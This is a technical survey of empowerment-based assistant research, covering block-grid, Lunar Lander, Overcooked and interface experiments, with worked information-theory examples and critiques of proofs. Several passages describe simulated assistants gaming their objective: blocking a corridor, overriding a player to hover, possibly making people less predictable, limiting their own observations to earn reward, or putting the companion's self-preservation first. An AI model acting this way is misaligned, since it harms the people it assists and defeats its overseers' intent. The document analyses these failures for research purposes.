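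The robot must also assume something about what people will do. Salge and Polani describe a computer game in which an empowerment-seeking companion follows a player who can shoot arrows. The companion's model gave all the player's actions the same probability, including the shot that would kill the companion, so the companion kept out of the line of fire. It became less inclined to flee once the designers ruled out that shot in the model.

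The three capacities can conflict. In another scene, enemies threatened both the companion and the player. The companion maximised a weighted sum of the capacities, so it first saved itself, let the player take minor damage, and then killed the enemies. This breaks Asimov's order of priority, although the player may well prefer a small wound to losing the companion. Under a strict order, the robot would never attend to anything but the person's empowerment, because some action nearly always raises it slightly. Salge and Polani conjecture that human empowerment alone would be enough with a sufficiently long horizon, because the robot would then preserve itself to help later.

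A robot with a short horizon might stop a bullet, but it would also resist rules that limit people now but benefit them later, such as environmental regulations. Salge and Polani offered these simulations as proofs of principle and did not test the idea with human participants.

### Moving blocks for a trapped person

In 2020, Du and colleagues trained an assistant based on the proposal, with the reward $R + c\,\mathcal{E}_{\text{human}}$. In their first test, a simulated person on a grid walks straight towards a goal that the assistant can't observe. Blocks too heavy for the person to move stand in the way, and the assistant can push them into neighbouring free cells.

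To score a situation, Du and colleagues sampled 1,000 trajectories, counted the distinct combinations of final positions of the person and the blocks, and took the logarithm of that count. Salge, Glackin and Polani had used the same sparse sampling in their world of blocks. The calculation assumes that the person can enter any free neighbouring cell.

Suppose a person has blocks on all four sides, the horizon is two steps, and only the person's position counts. The person can reach only their own cell, which gives 0 bits. If the assistant clears the north side, the person can reach 5 cells, or 2.32 bits. Clearing the south side as well raises this to 9 cells (3.17 bits), then the east side to 11 (3.46 bits) and the west side to 13 (3.70 bits). The first opening adds more bits than the other three together. It adds even more with a long horizon, since the person can walk around the remaining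 blocks to almost any cell.

Du and colleagues compared this assistant with one that inferred the person's goal. They ran 100 trials with random goals in each of two layouts. Two blocks trapped the person in a corner in the first layout, and four blocks surrounded the person at the centre in the second. A trial failed if the person did not reach the goal within 1,000 steps. The table lists the success rate and the average number of steps in successful trials.

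| Assistant | Corner | Centre |
|---|---|---|
| Goal inference, two candidates, true goal included | 100%, 4.35 steps | 100%, 2.57 steps |
| Goal inference, two candidates, true goal missing | 92%, 4.51 steps | 55%, 3.30 steps |
| Goal inference, every cell a candidate | 90%, 4.35 steps | 50%, 2.27 steps |
| Empowerment, by counting end states | 100%, 5.24 steps | 100%, 4.80 steps |
| Empowerment, by variance | 99%, 8.79 steps | 100%, 6.71 steps |
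| Assistant that knows the goal | 100%, 4.10 steps | 100%, 1.91 steps |

Goal inference was the best method when it had a short list that included the true goal. When the list was long or left out the true goal, the assistant sometimes pushed a block onto the goal. The person then waited beside the block, which gave the assistant no further evidence, and neither made progress. When it counted end states, the empowerment-based assistant freed the person every time. Du and colleagues note that switching to empowerment would have ended the deadlock, because moving the block away from the person raises the person's empowerment. They suggest combining the two methods.

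The drawback was that the person walked further, taking 4.80 steps on average in the centre layout, compared with 1.91 when the assistant knew the goal. This is probably partly because an assistant that doesn't know the goal may open the wrong side. The step averages also make goal inference look better than it was, because they leave out failed trials, which were half of all trials in one case.

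The deadlock is a weakness of this version of goal inference, because an assistant could have escaped it by treating waiting beside a block as a sign that the goal was underneath. The grid was also an easy case for random sampling, because a person who walks at random from an open cell soon reaches many others. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* tested *AvE* on harder grids with more blocks, where it did worse than an assistant that acted at random.

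### A door that takes six exact moves

Random rollouts can miss a door just as they missed the bridge over the lava. Suppose the door opens only after six exact moves, and the person has four options at each move. One sequence in $4^6 = 4{,}096$ opens it, so the probability that 1,000 random rollouts include that sequence is

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{4096}\right)^{1000} = 0.22$$

In the other 78% of estimates, the score is the same whether or not the door works, so an assistant that pushes a heavy block in front of the door would usually not lower the score. It takes about 12,300 rollouts to have a 95% chance of finding the door. With a code of eight moves instead of six, 1,000 rollouts find it only 1.5% of the time.

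A person who wants to leave and knows the moves will make them every time. Even when the rollouts go through the door, it adds little to the score. If they reach 60 end states inside the room and one beyond the door, the door adds $\log_2(61/60)$, or about 0.02 bits, however much space lies behind it.

### Variance instead of counting

Counting end states doesn't work in a continuous world, because nearly every rollout ends in a different state. Du and colleagues therefore used the variance of the end states instead in their second test.

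The test was Lunar Lander, a computer game in which the player uses a main thruster and two side thrusters to land a small spacecraft between two flags. Most people find it very difficult. A *copilot*, an assistant that can override the player's inputs, received a bonus equal to the variance of the lander's final position over 10 random rollouts. If the positions are normally distributed, a variance estimated from only ten draws has a standard error of nearly half the true value. These errors can average out over many training steps, and the calculation is fast enough for the copilot to learn while a person plays.

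As a check, Du and colleagues mapped the variance score for a pendulum and found that, like empowerment, it was highest in the upright position. But the two measures can rank states in opposite orders, as the following cases show. In each case, all the listed end positions are equally likely.

| What determines the end position | Possible end positions | Variance | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
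| The person chooses between two distant places | 0, 10 | 25 | 1 bit |
| The person chooses among five nearby places | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2 | 2.32 bits |
| The wind alone | 0, 10 | 25 | 0 bits |

Variance depends on how far apart the outcomes are, while empowerment depends on how many the person can tell apart and bring about. Someone might prefer two distant places to five nearby ones, so the first disagreement is not always an error. The third case is clearly an error, because a person on a drifting raft without a paddle gets the same variance score as a person who can choose between the two distant places.

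Splitting the variance into two parts shows when this matters:

$$\operatorname{Var}(S_T) = \operatorname{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[S_T \mid A]\big) + \mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{Var}(S_T \mid A)\big]$$

The first part of the score is the spread that comes from choosing different actions, and the second is the spread that noise causes even when the actions stay the same. If the noise is equal in all states, it raises every score by the same amount, so only the first part affects the ranking. Du and colleagues assume that the noise is equal in all states and small compared with the effect of the actions. They acknowledge that the method is sensitive to noise that varies between states. Where it does vary, an assistant can raise its reward by moving the person somewhere less predictable.

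Variance also depends on the units. Measuring in centimetres instead of metres multiplies it by 10,000, so the weight $c$ has to be adjusted to match. Du and colleagues tried weights from 0.00001 to 10 and got the best results with 0.001.

Rare outcomes get little weight here too. If the six-move door led to a lift that carried the person 64 metres away, the lift would add only about 1 square metre to the variance under random actions, because $64^2/4096 = 1$. If each estimate used ten rollouts, about one estimate in 400 would include the right sequence.

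### Simulated pilots and 20 players

The copilot in Lunar Lander was rewarded for landing at the right site as well as for empowerment. It couldn't observe where the site was and had only the player's last 20 inputs as a clue. It replaced an input only when it judged that input worse than the best available action by more than a set margin. The comparison copilot was the same except that it received no variance bonus, so the experiment tested whether adding empowerment to a task reward helps.

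Du and colleagues first paired the copilots with four simulated pilots, each with a different defect. The table lists the percentage of successful landings with the best copilot of each kind, averaged over ten runs.

| Simulated pilot | No copilot | Copilot without bonus | Copilot with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 0 | 5.9 | 9.7 |
| Repeats its last action 85% of the time | 11.9 | 38.4 | 37.3 |
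| Chooses a wrong action 30% of the time | 11.6 | 8.5 | 30.7 |
| Steers sideways but never uses the main thruster | 0 | 2.8 | 10.8 |

The bonus helped three of the four pilots and made little difference to the fourth. The pilot that made random mistakes gained the most. It had done worse with the ordinary copilot than alone.

In the study with people, 20 participants practised for 25 games and then played 50 games with each copilot. Du and colleagues balanced the order of the copilots so that practice would not favour either one, and did not tell participants how the copilots differed. Both copilots had trained for 500 games with the pilot that repeats its actions, and they continued to learn during play. Participants landed successfully in 33% of games with the bonus and 17% without it (p < 0.0001).

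The survey results were weaker. Participants rated seven statements about each copilot from 1 to 7. Only one difference was significant after correcting for the number of questions. Participants agreed more strongly that the copilot with the bonus had made parts of the task easier (6.4 against 5.55, corrected p = 0.007). They also agreed more strongly that they had enough control over the lander with this copilot (4.7 against 3.6), but this difference was not significant after the correction (p = 0.175). In their comments, they described a steadier lander and less control over the side thrusters.

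The study is good evidence that the bonus improved landings, but it does not establish that players gained influence. A bonus for flying slowly and upright might have worked as well, but the study didn't test one. When the weight $c$ was too high, the copilot overrode the player and hovered, probably because a lander can drift to many places while it is in the air but to none after it lands. Landing is the player's goal, but it lowers the score, as entering the corridor did on the map with the hall.

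### Measuring another agent's choice by watching it

Random rollouts require a simulator, which a robot in someone's kitchen doesn't have. Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021), in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, instead estimated how much choice another agent has from the transitions that a helper observes. They call the agent that receives help the *leader*, and they define three measures:

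- *Discrete choice* is the number of states that the leader can reach in $n$ steps.
- *Entropic choice* is the entropy of the leader's state after $n$ steps, $H(S_{t+n} \mid s_t)$.
- *Immediate choice* is the entropy of the leader's next action, $H(\pi_L(a \mid s_t))$.

All three measures use the leader's own policy, not random actions, and methods from 2024 onwards applied the same idea to people. If the leader knows the six moves that open the door and often makes them, the door counts. In small worlds, the helper records how often the leader moves from each state to every other state and calculates the first two measures from these frequencies. It does this separately for each of its own positions, so that the helper's movements don't count as variety for the leader.

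Entropic choice equals mutual information only in a world without randomness, because it doesn't subtract the effect of noise. On the drifting raft, entropic choice is 1 bit even though the person's influence is zero.

Another drawback of immediate choice is that a leader that knows what it wants scores low. In the room with one door and three idle actions, a leader that opens the door 97% of the time and takes each idle action 1% of the time has an immediate choice of 0.24 bits, while a leader that acts at random has 2 bits. A helper rewarded for immediate choice would get more reward by keeping the leader undecided.

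Franzmeyer and colleagues first tested discrete and entropic choice in two small grids. In one, the leader had to pass through a door to reach an apple, and the door stayed open only while the helper stood on a switch. In the other, the apple lay at the end of a corridor that the helper could block. With a long horizon and enough weight on future rewards, the helper held the door open and kept clear of the corridor. With a short horizon and the same weight on future rewards, the helper blocked the entrance to the corridor, because the leader has few options inside a dead end, and so kept the leader from the apple, its only goal.

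Franzmeyer and colleagues ran Du and colleagues' method on the same grids with horizons from 1 to 12. The helper opened the door at horizons of 2 to 5 and left the corridor free at horizons of 1 and 2, so it succeeded in both grids only at a horizon of 2. The original program looked 10 steps ahead, which failed in both. Franzmeyer and colleagues suspect that the method's score mixed the helper's own influence with the leader's. A designer who doesn't know the leader's goal has no obvious way to find the horizon that works.

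For larger tests, Franzmeyer and colleagues used immediate choice because it takes much less computation. In a foraging game, two agents must stand on different sides of an apple to collect it. With a cooperative partner, the leader's immediate choice averaged 55% of its maximum and its reward was 94% of the maximum. With a random partner, these figures were 19% and 4%. A helper trained to increase the leader's immediate choice eventually did about as well as one trained on the leader's own reward. In a game of tag, three helpers learned to shield the leader from its pursuers, and the leader was caught less often than with helpers trained on its reward. The researchers attribute this to more frequent feedback, since the leader's reward changes mainly when a pursuer catches it.

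In both games they calculated immediate choice directly from the leader's policy, so neither test involved estimating it from observation. The leaders were trained programs with fixed policies. But a person might become hesitant or confused in response to a helper, and this measure would count that as more choice.

### Interfaces and scrambled keys

Some assistants translate a person's signals into actions, as a prosthetic limb does with signals from muscles, rather than acting beside the person. In *First Contact*, Reddy, Levine and Dragan (2022) wanted to train such an interface without knowing the user's task. One option is to maximise $I(x; s' \mid s)$, the mutual information between the user's command $x$ and the next state $s'$, given the current state $s$. However, this quantity can stay the same when an interface becomes much harder to use. For example, if someone scrambles the letters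 on a keyboard, each key still produces exactly one letter, so the mutual information doesn't change as long as people press each key as often as before. Work in 2026 proved a general version of this relabelling problem.

Reddy and colleagues assume that people give less erratic commands when an interface is intuitive. They therefore add $I(s; x)$, which measures how closely the commands depend on the situation:

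$$I(s;x) + I(x;s' \mid s) = H(x) - H(x \mid s, s')$$

For example, a person types on a keyboard with four keys while a screen shows which of four equally frequent letters to type next. With a familiar layout, the person always presses the right key. The first term is then 2 bits and the second is zero, because the command never varies for a given letter. With a scrambled layout, the person might press the right key half the time and otherwise one of the other three at random. The first term then falls to 0.21 bits and the second rises to 1.79 bits. The scrambled keyboard therefore scores higher on the second term alone, but the sum is 2 bits for both keyboards.

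The sum cannot distinguish the layouts here because the term for erratic commands, $H(x \mid s)$, cancels out. The objective can still distinguish interfaces when the next state only partly reveals the command, or when a bad interface makes people's commands less varied overall. The added term therefore doesn't solve the scrambled-keyboard problem in general, and the support for the method comes from its experiments.

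In one experiment, 12 participants steered a cursor with a mouse whose direction the interface had rotated by an unknown angle. A neural network estimated the mutual information from their movements, and a search algorithm proposed new angles to increase it. In under 30 minutes of training, the method found angles that let people reach the targets faster than random angles did. It usually settled near 0 or 180 degrees. Participants could easily compensate for a complete reversal, and they found angles near 90 degrees hardest. They agreed more strongly that the system had improved over time (5.83 against 3.33 on a seven-point scale), but a small rise in their sense of control was not significant.

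Every rotation maps mouse movements to cursor movements one to one, so the differences in score must have come largely from how people behaved. With a confusing rotation, for example, some people got stuck at the edge of the screen, where many commands have no effect. In a harder test, the first author learned to play Lunar Lander with hand gestures. After 200 games he usually avoided crashing and occasionally landed. The result is promising but comes from a single expert user.

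Reddy and colleagues also applied their score to 540,000 recorded time steps from earlier studies, in which people typed with their eyes, controlled a simulated robot arm or played Lunar Lander. The score predicted how well people did in four of five settings, with an average rank correlation of 0.43.

In one set of Lunar Lander recordings, the correlation was strongly negative when Reddy and colleagues used the state one step later, but positive when they used the state at the end of the game. The assistant in that study prevented crashes by ignoring many of the player's commands, so the commands had little effect on the next state. But keeping the lander in the air gave the player more influence over where the game ended. Reddy and colleagues could tell that the longer horizon was better because these recordings included the players' true rewards, which an assistant that doesn't know the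 task would not have.

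## From 2024: sampling the human's own actions

In 2024, *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, by Myers, Ellis and colleagues, proposed scoring a person's situation by what the person does in it, instead of by what random actions could reach. This measure, called effective empowerment, is the assistant's objective. The assistant can estimate it from records of behaviour, without a simulator or a list of goals. Franzmeyer and colleagues had already measured choice under the leader's own policy, but in their larger tests they read that policy from the program that controlled the leader.

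Myers and colleagues define the objective as

$$\mathcal{E}(\pi_H,\pi_R) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\, I(A^H_t;\, S^+ \mid s_t)\right]$$

where $\pi_H$ and $\pi_R$ are the policies of the human and the assistant, $A^H_t$ is the human's action at step $t$, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor below 1. The future state $S^+$ lies a random number of steps ahead. That number follows a geometric distribution, so nearer times are more likely, with an average of about 10 steps at $\gamma = 0.9$ and 100 at $\gamma = 0.99$. Because of the sum over time, the assistant gains from leading the person to places where their actions will matter later.

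The formula has no maximum, so actions are drawn from the person's own policy. Ji and colleagues trace this version to a 2011 thesis by Philippe Capdepuy, who called it *actualized empowerment*. The input is a single action instead of a sequence, and after that action both the person and the assistant act as usual.

Sampling the human's own actions solves the problem of the door that takes six exact moves, which 1,000 random rollouts usually miss. Suppose half the people who stand at the panel want to leave and know the code, while the other half stay. If only a person's position counts and $\gamma = 0.99$, the first press carries about 0.86 bits of information. An assistant that blocked the door would reduce this to zero. The tray of loose beads is also no longer a problem, because an arrangement that nobody makes adds nothing to the score.

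A measure of single actions can miss influence that several actions have together. Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example that works like a staircase light with two switches. A person sets both switches at random, one after the other, and the light comes on only if their positions differ. Together, the two actions determine the light and carry 1 bit of information about it. The first action alone carries none, and neither does the second if the state doesn't include the first switch's position. In their theoretical analysis, Myers and colleagues avoid this problem by including the full history of states and human actions in the state.

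### The contrastive estimator

Mutual information is the average of a log ratio, which compares how likely the future state was given the person's action with how likely it was without knowing that action:

$$\log\frac{P(s^+\mid s,a^H)}{P(s^+\mid s)}$$

Either probability is very hard to learn directly in a large world, so Myers and colleagues train networks to recognise which present and future states belong together. They call their method *Empowerment via Successor Representations* (ESR).

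1. Let the human and the assistant act together, and record each state, both actions, and a state from later in the same episode.
2. Train three networks, each of which turns its input into a list of numbers, called a representation. The first, $\phi(s,a^R,a^H)$, receives the state and both actions. The second, $\phi'(s,a^R)$, receives the state and the assistant's action but not the human's. The third, $\psi(s^+)$, receives the future state.
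3. Take a batch of $N$ records and train $\phi$ and $\psi$ to match each present with its own future among the $N$ candidates. For record $i$, training increases

$$\log\frac{e^{\phi_i^\top\psi_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{\phi_i^\top\psi_j}}$$

   and a matching term for finding the right present for each future. This is the first contrastive loss.
4. Do the same with $\phi'$ in place of $\phi$. This is the second contrastive loss.
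5. Use the difference between the two inner products as the assistant's reward, $r = (\phi - \phi')^\top\psi(s^+)$.

With ideal training, each inner product equals a log ratio up to a constant:

$$\phi^\top\psi = \log\frac{P(s^+\mid s,a^R,a^H)}{C_1\,P(s^+)}, \qquad \phi'^\top\psi = \log\frac{P(s^+\mid s,a^R)}{C_2\,P(s^+)}$$

Subtracting removes $P(s^+)$, the overall frequency of the future state, and leaves the log ratio for the human's action plus a constant. The constant doesn't affect which assistant policy is best, provided the assistant can't change how long an episode lasts.

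The first loss alone would measure the wrong thing. Belikov shows that when the other candidates come from all over the records, the result is the information that the state and action together carry about the future:

$$I(S,A;S^+) = I(S;S^+) + I(A;S^+\mid S)$$

The term $I(S;S^+)$ is high whenever the present predicts the future, even if the person cannot affect it. Suppose recorded futures fall equally often in each of eight rooms. A person locked in one room will still be there later, so the first inner product is $\log_2 8 = 3$ bits (leaving out the constants). The person's action makes no difference, so the second inner product is also 3 bits and the reward is zero. If the person instead chooses each of two rooms half the time, the first inner product is still 3 bits, the second is $\log_2(0.5/0.125) = 2$ bits, and the reward is 1 bit.

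An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm then trains the assistant on this reward, while the networks keep learning from new records. The reward for a single step is noisy because it depends on one randomly chosen future. Myers and colleagues derived a version that averages over futures by assuming that the representations are normally distributed, but it worked less well.

Myers and colleagues found that, on grids with blocks, the assistant learned much better when both $\phi$ and $\phi'$ received the assistant's action, especially when there were many blocks. They also found that an assistant that optimized only the immediate reward did far worse than one with a discount of 0.9.

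The method requires the assistant to observe the human's actions, which is difficult in many real settings. It also assumes that both agents share the same state. Myers and colleagues warn that an assistant that can restrict its own observations might exploit this to earn reward without helping.

### Block grids and a cooking game

The first test used the grid and the simulated person from *AvE*, with 2, 5, 7 or 10 blocks. With two blocks, ESR learned more slowly than *AvE* but eventually earned a similar reward. With more blocks, neither *AvE* nor the two methods of inferring what the person wanted did well, and ESR did better than all three.

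The second test was Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen. The simulated person was a program that imitates recorded play. It picked up ingredients and cooked them, while the assistant moved ingredients and dishes. The table lists the average reward in three kitchens. "Reward inference" refers to an assistant that first estimates the player's reward function from behaviour.

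| Kitchen | ESR | Reward inference | *AvE* | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |

ESR had the highest score in every kitchen. Reward inference did no better than a random assistant in two kitchens and much worse in the third, so ESR's win over reward inference is weak evidence that empowerment is better than inferring goals in general. The most informative comparison is with the random assistant, which ESR outscored by 32% in the Cramped Room, 21% in Asymmetric Advantages and 40% in the Coordination Ring. Myers and colleagues did not include an assistant trained on the game's true score, so it is unclear how much of the possible improvement ESR achieved.

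In one game in the Coordination Ring, the assistant ignored a nearly full pot, waited until the player had put an onion into an empty one, and then added another. Myers and colleagues explain that the assistant was trying to increase the effect of the player's actions. An assistant trained on the score might have finished the fuller pot first.

These results show that a system can learn the score from images and that the score can usefully guide an assistant in a cooperative task. They don't show that it helps real people, since the experiments used programs in place of humans. Other researchers soon applied effective empowerment to different problems, and *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) uses it to measure how much empowerment bystanders lose when an assistant helps someone else.

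### A hall with four exits and a door with two outcomes

Effective empowerment and capacity can rank two places in opposite orders. Suppose a hall has four exits, each leading to a different place. A person takes the north exit 97% of the time and each of the other three 1% of the time. Elsewhere, a door leads to two corridors, and the same person takes each half the time.

Since every choice has its own outcome, effective empowerment equals the entropy of the person's choices. For the hall this is

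$$0.97\log_2\frac{1}{0.97} + 3\times 0.01\log_2\frac{1}{0.01} = 0.04 + 0.20 = 0.24 \text{ bits}$$

| Place | Capacity | Effective empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Hall | 2 bits | 0.24 bits |
| Door | 1 bit | 1 bit |

An assistant that maximised capacity would bring the person to the hall, and one that maximised effective empowerment would bring them to the door. The hall would have the higher effective empowerment only if the person took the north exit less than about 81% of the time.

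Neither number determines which place is better for the person. If the three unpopular exits lead to broom cupboards, the hall's capacity includes options that nobody wants. If the north exit leads to the person's office and the corridors don't, the person is better off in the hall, and effective empowerment is low there only because they know where they are going.

### Average and maximum divergence

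Myers and colleagues also give a geometric interpretation of their objective. Each action leads to a distribution over future states, and they claim that mutual information equals the largest divergence of any of these distributions from the average one:

$$I(A;S^+\mid s) = \max_a D_{\text{KL}}\big[\,p(s^+\mid s,a)\ \big\|\ p(s^+\mid s)\,\big]$$

On this view, the assistant enlarges the set of futures that the person can bring about. But the equation is false for most policies, because mutual information is the *average* of these divergences, weighted by how often the person takes each action.

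The hall is a counterexample. The north exit's outcome has a divergence of $\log_2(1/0.97) = 0.04$ bits, and each of the others has a divergence of $\log_2(1/0.01) = 6.64$ bits. The average is 0.24 bits, but the maximum is 6.64. The maximum also increases as the person takes an exit less often, reaching about 10 bits for one taken one time in a thousand. At the door, both outcomes have a divergence of 1 bit, so the average and the maximum are equal.

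They agree at the door because the person's choices there happen to achieve capacity. The same happens at the end of the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, when the divergences of all the actions still in use are equal. Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine had stated the relation correctly in *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2021). Ji and colleagues extend it to potential empowerment:

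$$\mathcal{E}_{\text{pot}}(s_0) = \min_{q}\ \max_{p}\ D_{\text{KL}}(p\ \|\ q)$$

Here $p$ ranges over all distributions of future states that the agent can bring about, and $q$ is the central distribution that minimizes the largest divergence. For the hall, $q$ gives each of the four places probability 1/4, so each exit has a divergence of 2 bits, which is the capacity.

The error doesn't affect ESR's reward, which averages the log ratio over the actions the person takes, but it does affect what an assistant can be expected to do. Unlocking a fifth exit would enlarge the set of possible futures but add nothing to effective empowerment until the person started using the exit.

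### Does more influence mean more reward?

The main theorem in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* connects effective empowerment with how well the person does:

$$\sqrt{\mathcal{E}_\gamma(\pi_H,\pi_R)}\ \le\ \frac{\beta}{e}\,\mathcal{J}_\gamma(\pi_H)$$

Here $\mathcal{J}_\gamma$ is the person's average reward over all the reward functions they might have, on a scale from 0 to 1. The constant $\beta$ describes how reliably the person chooses good actions. At $\beta = 0$ they choose at random, and as $\beta$ grows they choose the best action more often.

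The theorem relies on four assumptions. The person is *Boltzmann-rational*, meaning they choose each action with probability proportional to $e^{\beta Q}$, where $Q$ is the action's long-term value. The possible reward functions are spread evenly, so that no state is more likely to be desirable than another. Every state must be reachable from every starting state with nonzero probability. Finally, $\gamma$ must be close enough to 1, which means a very long horizon.

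Rearranging the theorem gives a minimum for the person's average reward. If effective empowerment is 0.25 nats and $\beta = 2$, the average reward is at least $(e/2)\times 0.5 = 0.68$. With $\beta = 10$ and the same empowerment, the minimum is only 0.14. The minimum is therefore lower for people who choose well (higher $\beta$) than for people who often choose badly.

Over a long enough horizon, if every state stays reachable, a single action has almost no physical effect on where things end up. According to the proof, the action is still linked to the outcome because it reveals information about the person's reward function, which continues to guide their behaviour. In the experiments, the assistant learned with a discount of 0.9, and the theorem doesn't establish that this is close enough to 1.

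The proof also seems to have a gap. One step puts an upper bound of $(\beta\,\mathbb{E}[Q]/e)^2$ on the information an action carries about the reward function. Suppose a person chooses once between two actions, worth 1 and 0, and which one is the good one depends on which of two equally likely goals the person has. With $\beta = 1$, the person chooses the good action 73% of the time, so the choice carries 0.111 nats about the goal, but the bound is only 0.072. This example doesn't refute the theorem, because it has neither a long horizon nor evenly spread rewards. But the proof justifies the step by general properties of Boltzmann-rational choice, which the example also has, so it needs a further argument.

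The lower limit that Ji and colleagues proved for adapting to an unknown reward is a different bound. It applies to an agent that picks the best of its skills after learning its reward function:

$$J(s_0) \ge \frac{I(Z;S_+\mid s_0)}{c\sqrt{2\pi}}, \qquad c \approx 0.8$$

When rewards are isotropic, meaning that each state's reward is drawn independently from a normal distribution with a mean of zero, the best skill's average reward is at least about half the mutual information in nats. This bound doesn't require a long horizon. In a set of small test worlds, it was tightest when the agent had strong control over a few outcomes, and it loosened as the number of skills grew.

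A higher minimum doesn't guarantee a higher reward, as Ji and colleagues point out with an example of two worlds. In a version with numbers, a person in the first world can choose reliably between two places, which gives 1 bit of mutual information. A person in the second can aim for any of three places but reaches the intended one only 80% of the time, and otherwise lands in one of the other two at random, which gives 0.66 bits. Suppose the value of each place is an independent random draw with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and each person knows the values before choosing. The person with two places then gets 0.56 on average, and the person with three gets 0.59. An assistant that compared the worlds by mutual information would choose the first, even though its average reward is lower.

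### Habits, mistakes and confusion

Effective empowerment can't exceed the entropy of the person's actions:

$$I(A;S^+\mid s) \le H(A\mid s)$$

A person with a fixed habit therefore has an estimated empowerment of zero. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) applies this bound to writing, where an assistant can write the predictable text for the person.

The bound is a problem for physical safety. Suppose people leave a building by the fire exit one day in a thousand and by the main entrance on all other days. If the two lead to different places, the choice between them is worth about 0.011 bits. An assistant could gain almost 90 times as much by offering a choice between two mugs that people pick equally often, provided the mugs count as features of the state. Capacity would value both choices at 1 bit. Sampling the person's own actions removes options that nobody would ever use,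 but it also nearly removes options that people rarely use and badly need.

The result also depends on whose records the estimator combines. Suppose four employees each have their own exit from the hall and always use it. Analysing each employee separately gives 0 bits, while pooling their records without identifying them gives 2 bits. Pooling protects people with fixed habits in a varied population, because an assistant that blocked any of the four exits would lower the score. Similarly, if one person goes to four destinations equally often and always uses a different exit for each, the score is 2 bits when the state doesn't include the destination and 0 bits when it does.

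Ruiz-Serra and colleagues make this precise by splitting the information that a person's actions generate into a part that reveals the goal and a part that remains once the goal is known. The second part comes from randomness in how the person pursues the goal, such as exploration or error, so it disappears for someone who always pursues a given goal in the same way. They note that people who choose rationally tend to behave this way, while maximising the information in their actions requires randomness.

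An assistant might therefore gain by making people less predictable, like a helper rewarded for immediate choice. Suppose a person takes the north exit from the hall 97% of the time, but is equally likely to leave by any of the four exits after the assistant switches off the lights. Effective empowerment rises from 0.24 to 2 bits, although the person reaches the office far less often. Capacity is 2 bits in both cases, so an assistant that maximised capacity would gain nothing by switching off the lights.

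There is no sign that this happened in the Overcooked tests, where the players earned more reward with ESR than with a random assistant. But the simulated players didn't learn or lose confidence during the experiment, so an assistant could make them less predictable only by steering them into situations where they already acted erratically. Real people might also find the assistant itself confusing.

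The score doesn't detect mistakes that are perfectly consistent, as with the scrambled keyboard. If the labels for two equally popular floors in a lift are swapped, effective empowerment is still 1 bit, so an assistant would get no reward for correcting them. The reward might even be negative if some visitors hesitate at first and try both buttons.

People also give up options deliberately. Myers and colleagues mention a family that decides to have a child and then has fewer choices of holiday. An assistant that discouraged the decision might raise the family's score but would work against what the family wants. The discounted sum makes this more likely because it counts the loss of choice in every later year.

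### Estimating empowerment from logged data

ESR has to learn by trial and error, because the futures it records depend on how the assistant behaved when they were recorded. If an early version of the assistant kept pushing a block into the person's path, the records contain futures in which the person was stuck. Those records become misleading once the assistant has learned to clear the path. ESR therefore needs new experience as the assistant changes, and collecting it is slow and could be unpleasant or dangerous for a real person. Myers and colleagues suggest future work on evaluating new policies with old records.

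*Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration* (Garg, Myers and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that estimates empowerment entirely from logged transitions, each made up of a state, an action and the next state. The method doesn't need to know what policy produced them. Unlike ESR, it estimates potential empowerment. Garg and colleagues tested it on simulated robots, in experiments that included no human or assistant.

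The method trains 50 skills that nobody has to carry out. To predict where skill $z$ would lead, it uses a recursion over single steps:

$$p_z(s^+\mid s,a) = \gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,p_z(s^+\mid s') + (1-\gamma)\,\delta(s,s^+)$$

Here $\delta(s,s^+)$ is 1 if the future state is the present one and 0 otherwise. So the future state is either the present one, with probability $1-\gamma$, or a state that the skill would reach from the next state $s'$. Networks can learn to predict future states from separate transitions. If one record goes from the kitchen to the hall and another goes from the hall to the garden, the networks can predict that a skill could lead from the kitchen to the garden, although no single record does.

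Training then changes each skill so that its predicted futures differ more from those of the other skills. A penalty keeps the skills close to the recorded actions, because the predictions are unreliable for actions that the log doesn't contain. A state's score is the effective empowerment of the trained skills. The method also adds a little noise to the actions, because without it two skills with almost identical paths would count as fully distinct, as happened with continuous states in the work of Jung and colleagues.

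Since nobody can compute the true values in these worlds, Garg and colleagues checked whether the maps looked sensible. For a four-legged robot with a ball, the score was highest when the robot was near the ball, fell when it kicked the ball away and rose as it caught up. In a maze, the score was highest at two junctions and lower in corners and dead ends. In another maze, it dropped at the entrances to teleporters that send the agent to a random exit.

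They also adapted four older estimators to logged data. One has nearly the same design as ESR, with two contrastive losses and three representations. It measures the information between the recorded action and the future. Its map showed the broad pattern but was noisy, and the other three did worse. This comparison concerns potential empowerment, so it doesn't show how well ESR's design would estimate a person's effective empowerment from a log.

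The penalty for departing from the recorded behaviour had to be set carefully. On a log in which the robot almost always dribbled the ball when near it, a penalty ten times larger than usual made the map show low potential empowerment exactly at the ball, because the skills all copied the dribbling and so led to the same futures. On a more varied log, a much wider range of penalties worked. A log of a person with strong habits could produce the same error, and the method would then give low estimates of potential empowerment in places where the person had just never tried anything else.

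Garg and colleagues used the finished score to help robots explore when later learning to reach assigned goals. The researchers gave each action a bonus based on the highest score anywhere on the same path, including the part the robot had already completed, because adding the score directly to the reward could have kept the robots in places with high empowerment. The bonus improved on a standard learning method in five of nine combinations of task and log, and made little difference in the others. The researchers chose its weight separately for each combination, which may make the results look somewhat better than they would with a single fixed weight.

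If the log is varied enough, the method can measure potential empowerment without trial and error, but training an assistant still requires it. Avoiding it there too would take a log of both the person's and the assistant's actions, including the kinds of help that a better assistant would give. The recursion could then in principle predict the effects of a new assistant, using a model of the person's behaviour in place of the trained skills. But people may act differently with a new assistant, and a log made before it existed can't contain those reactions.

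## From 2025: estimating empowerment when actions are text

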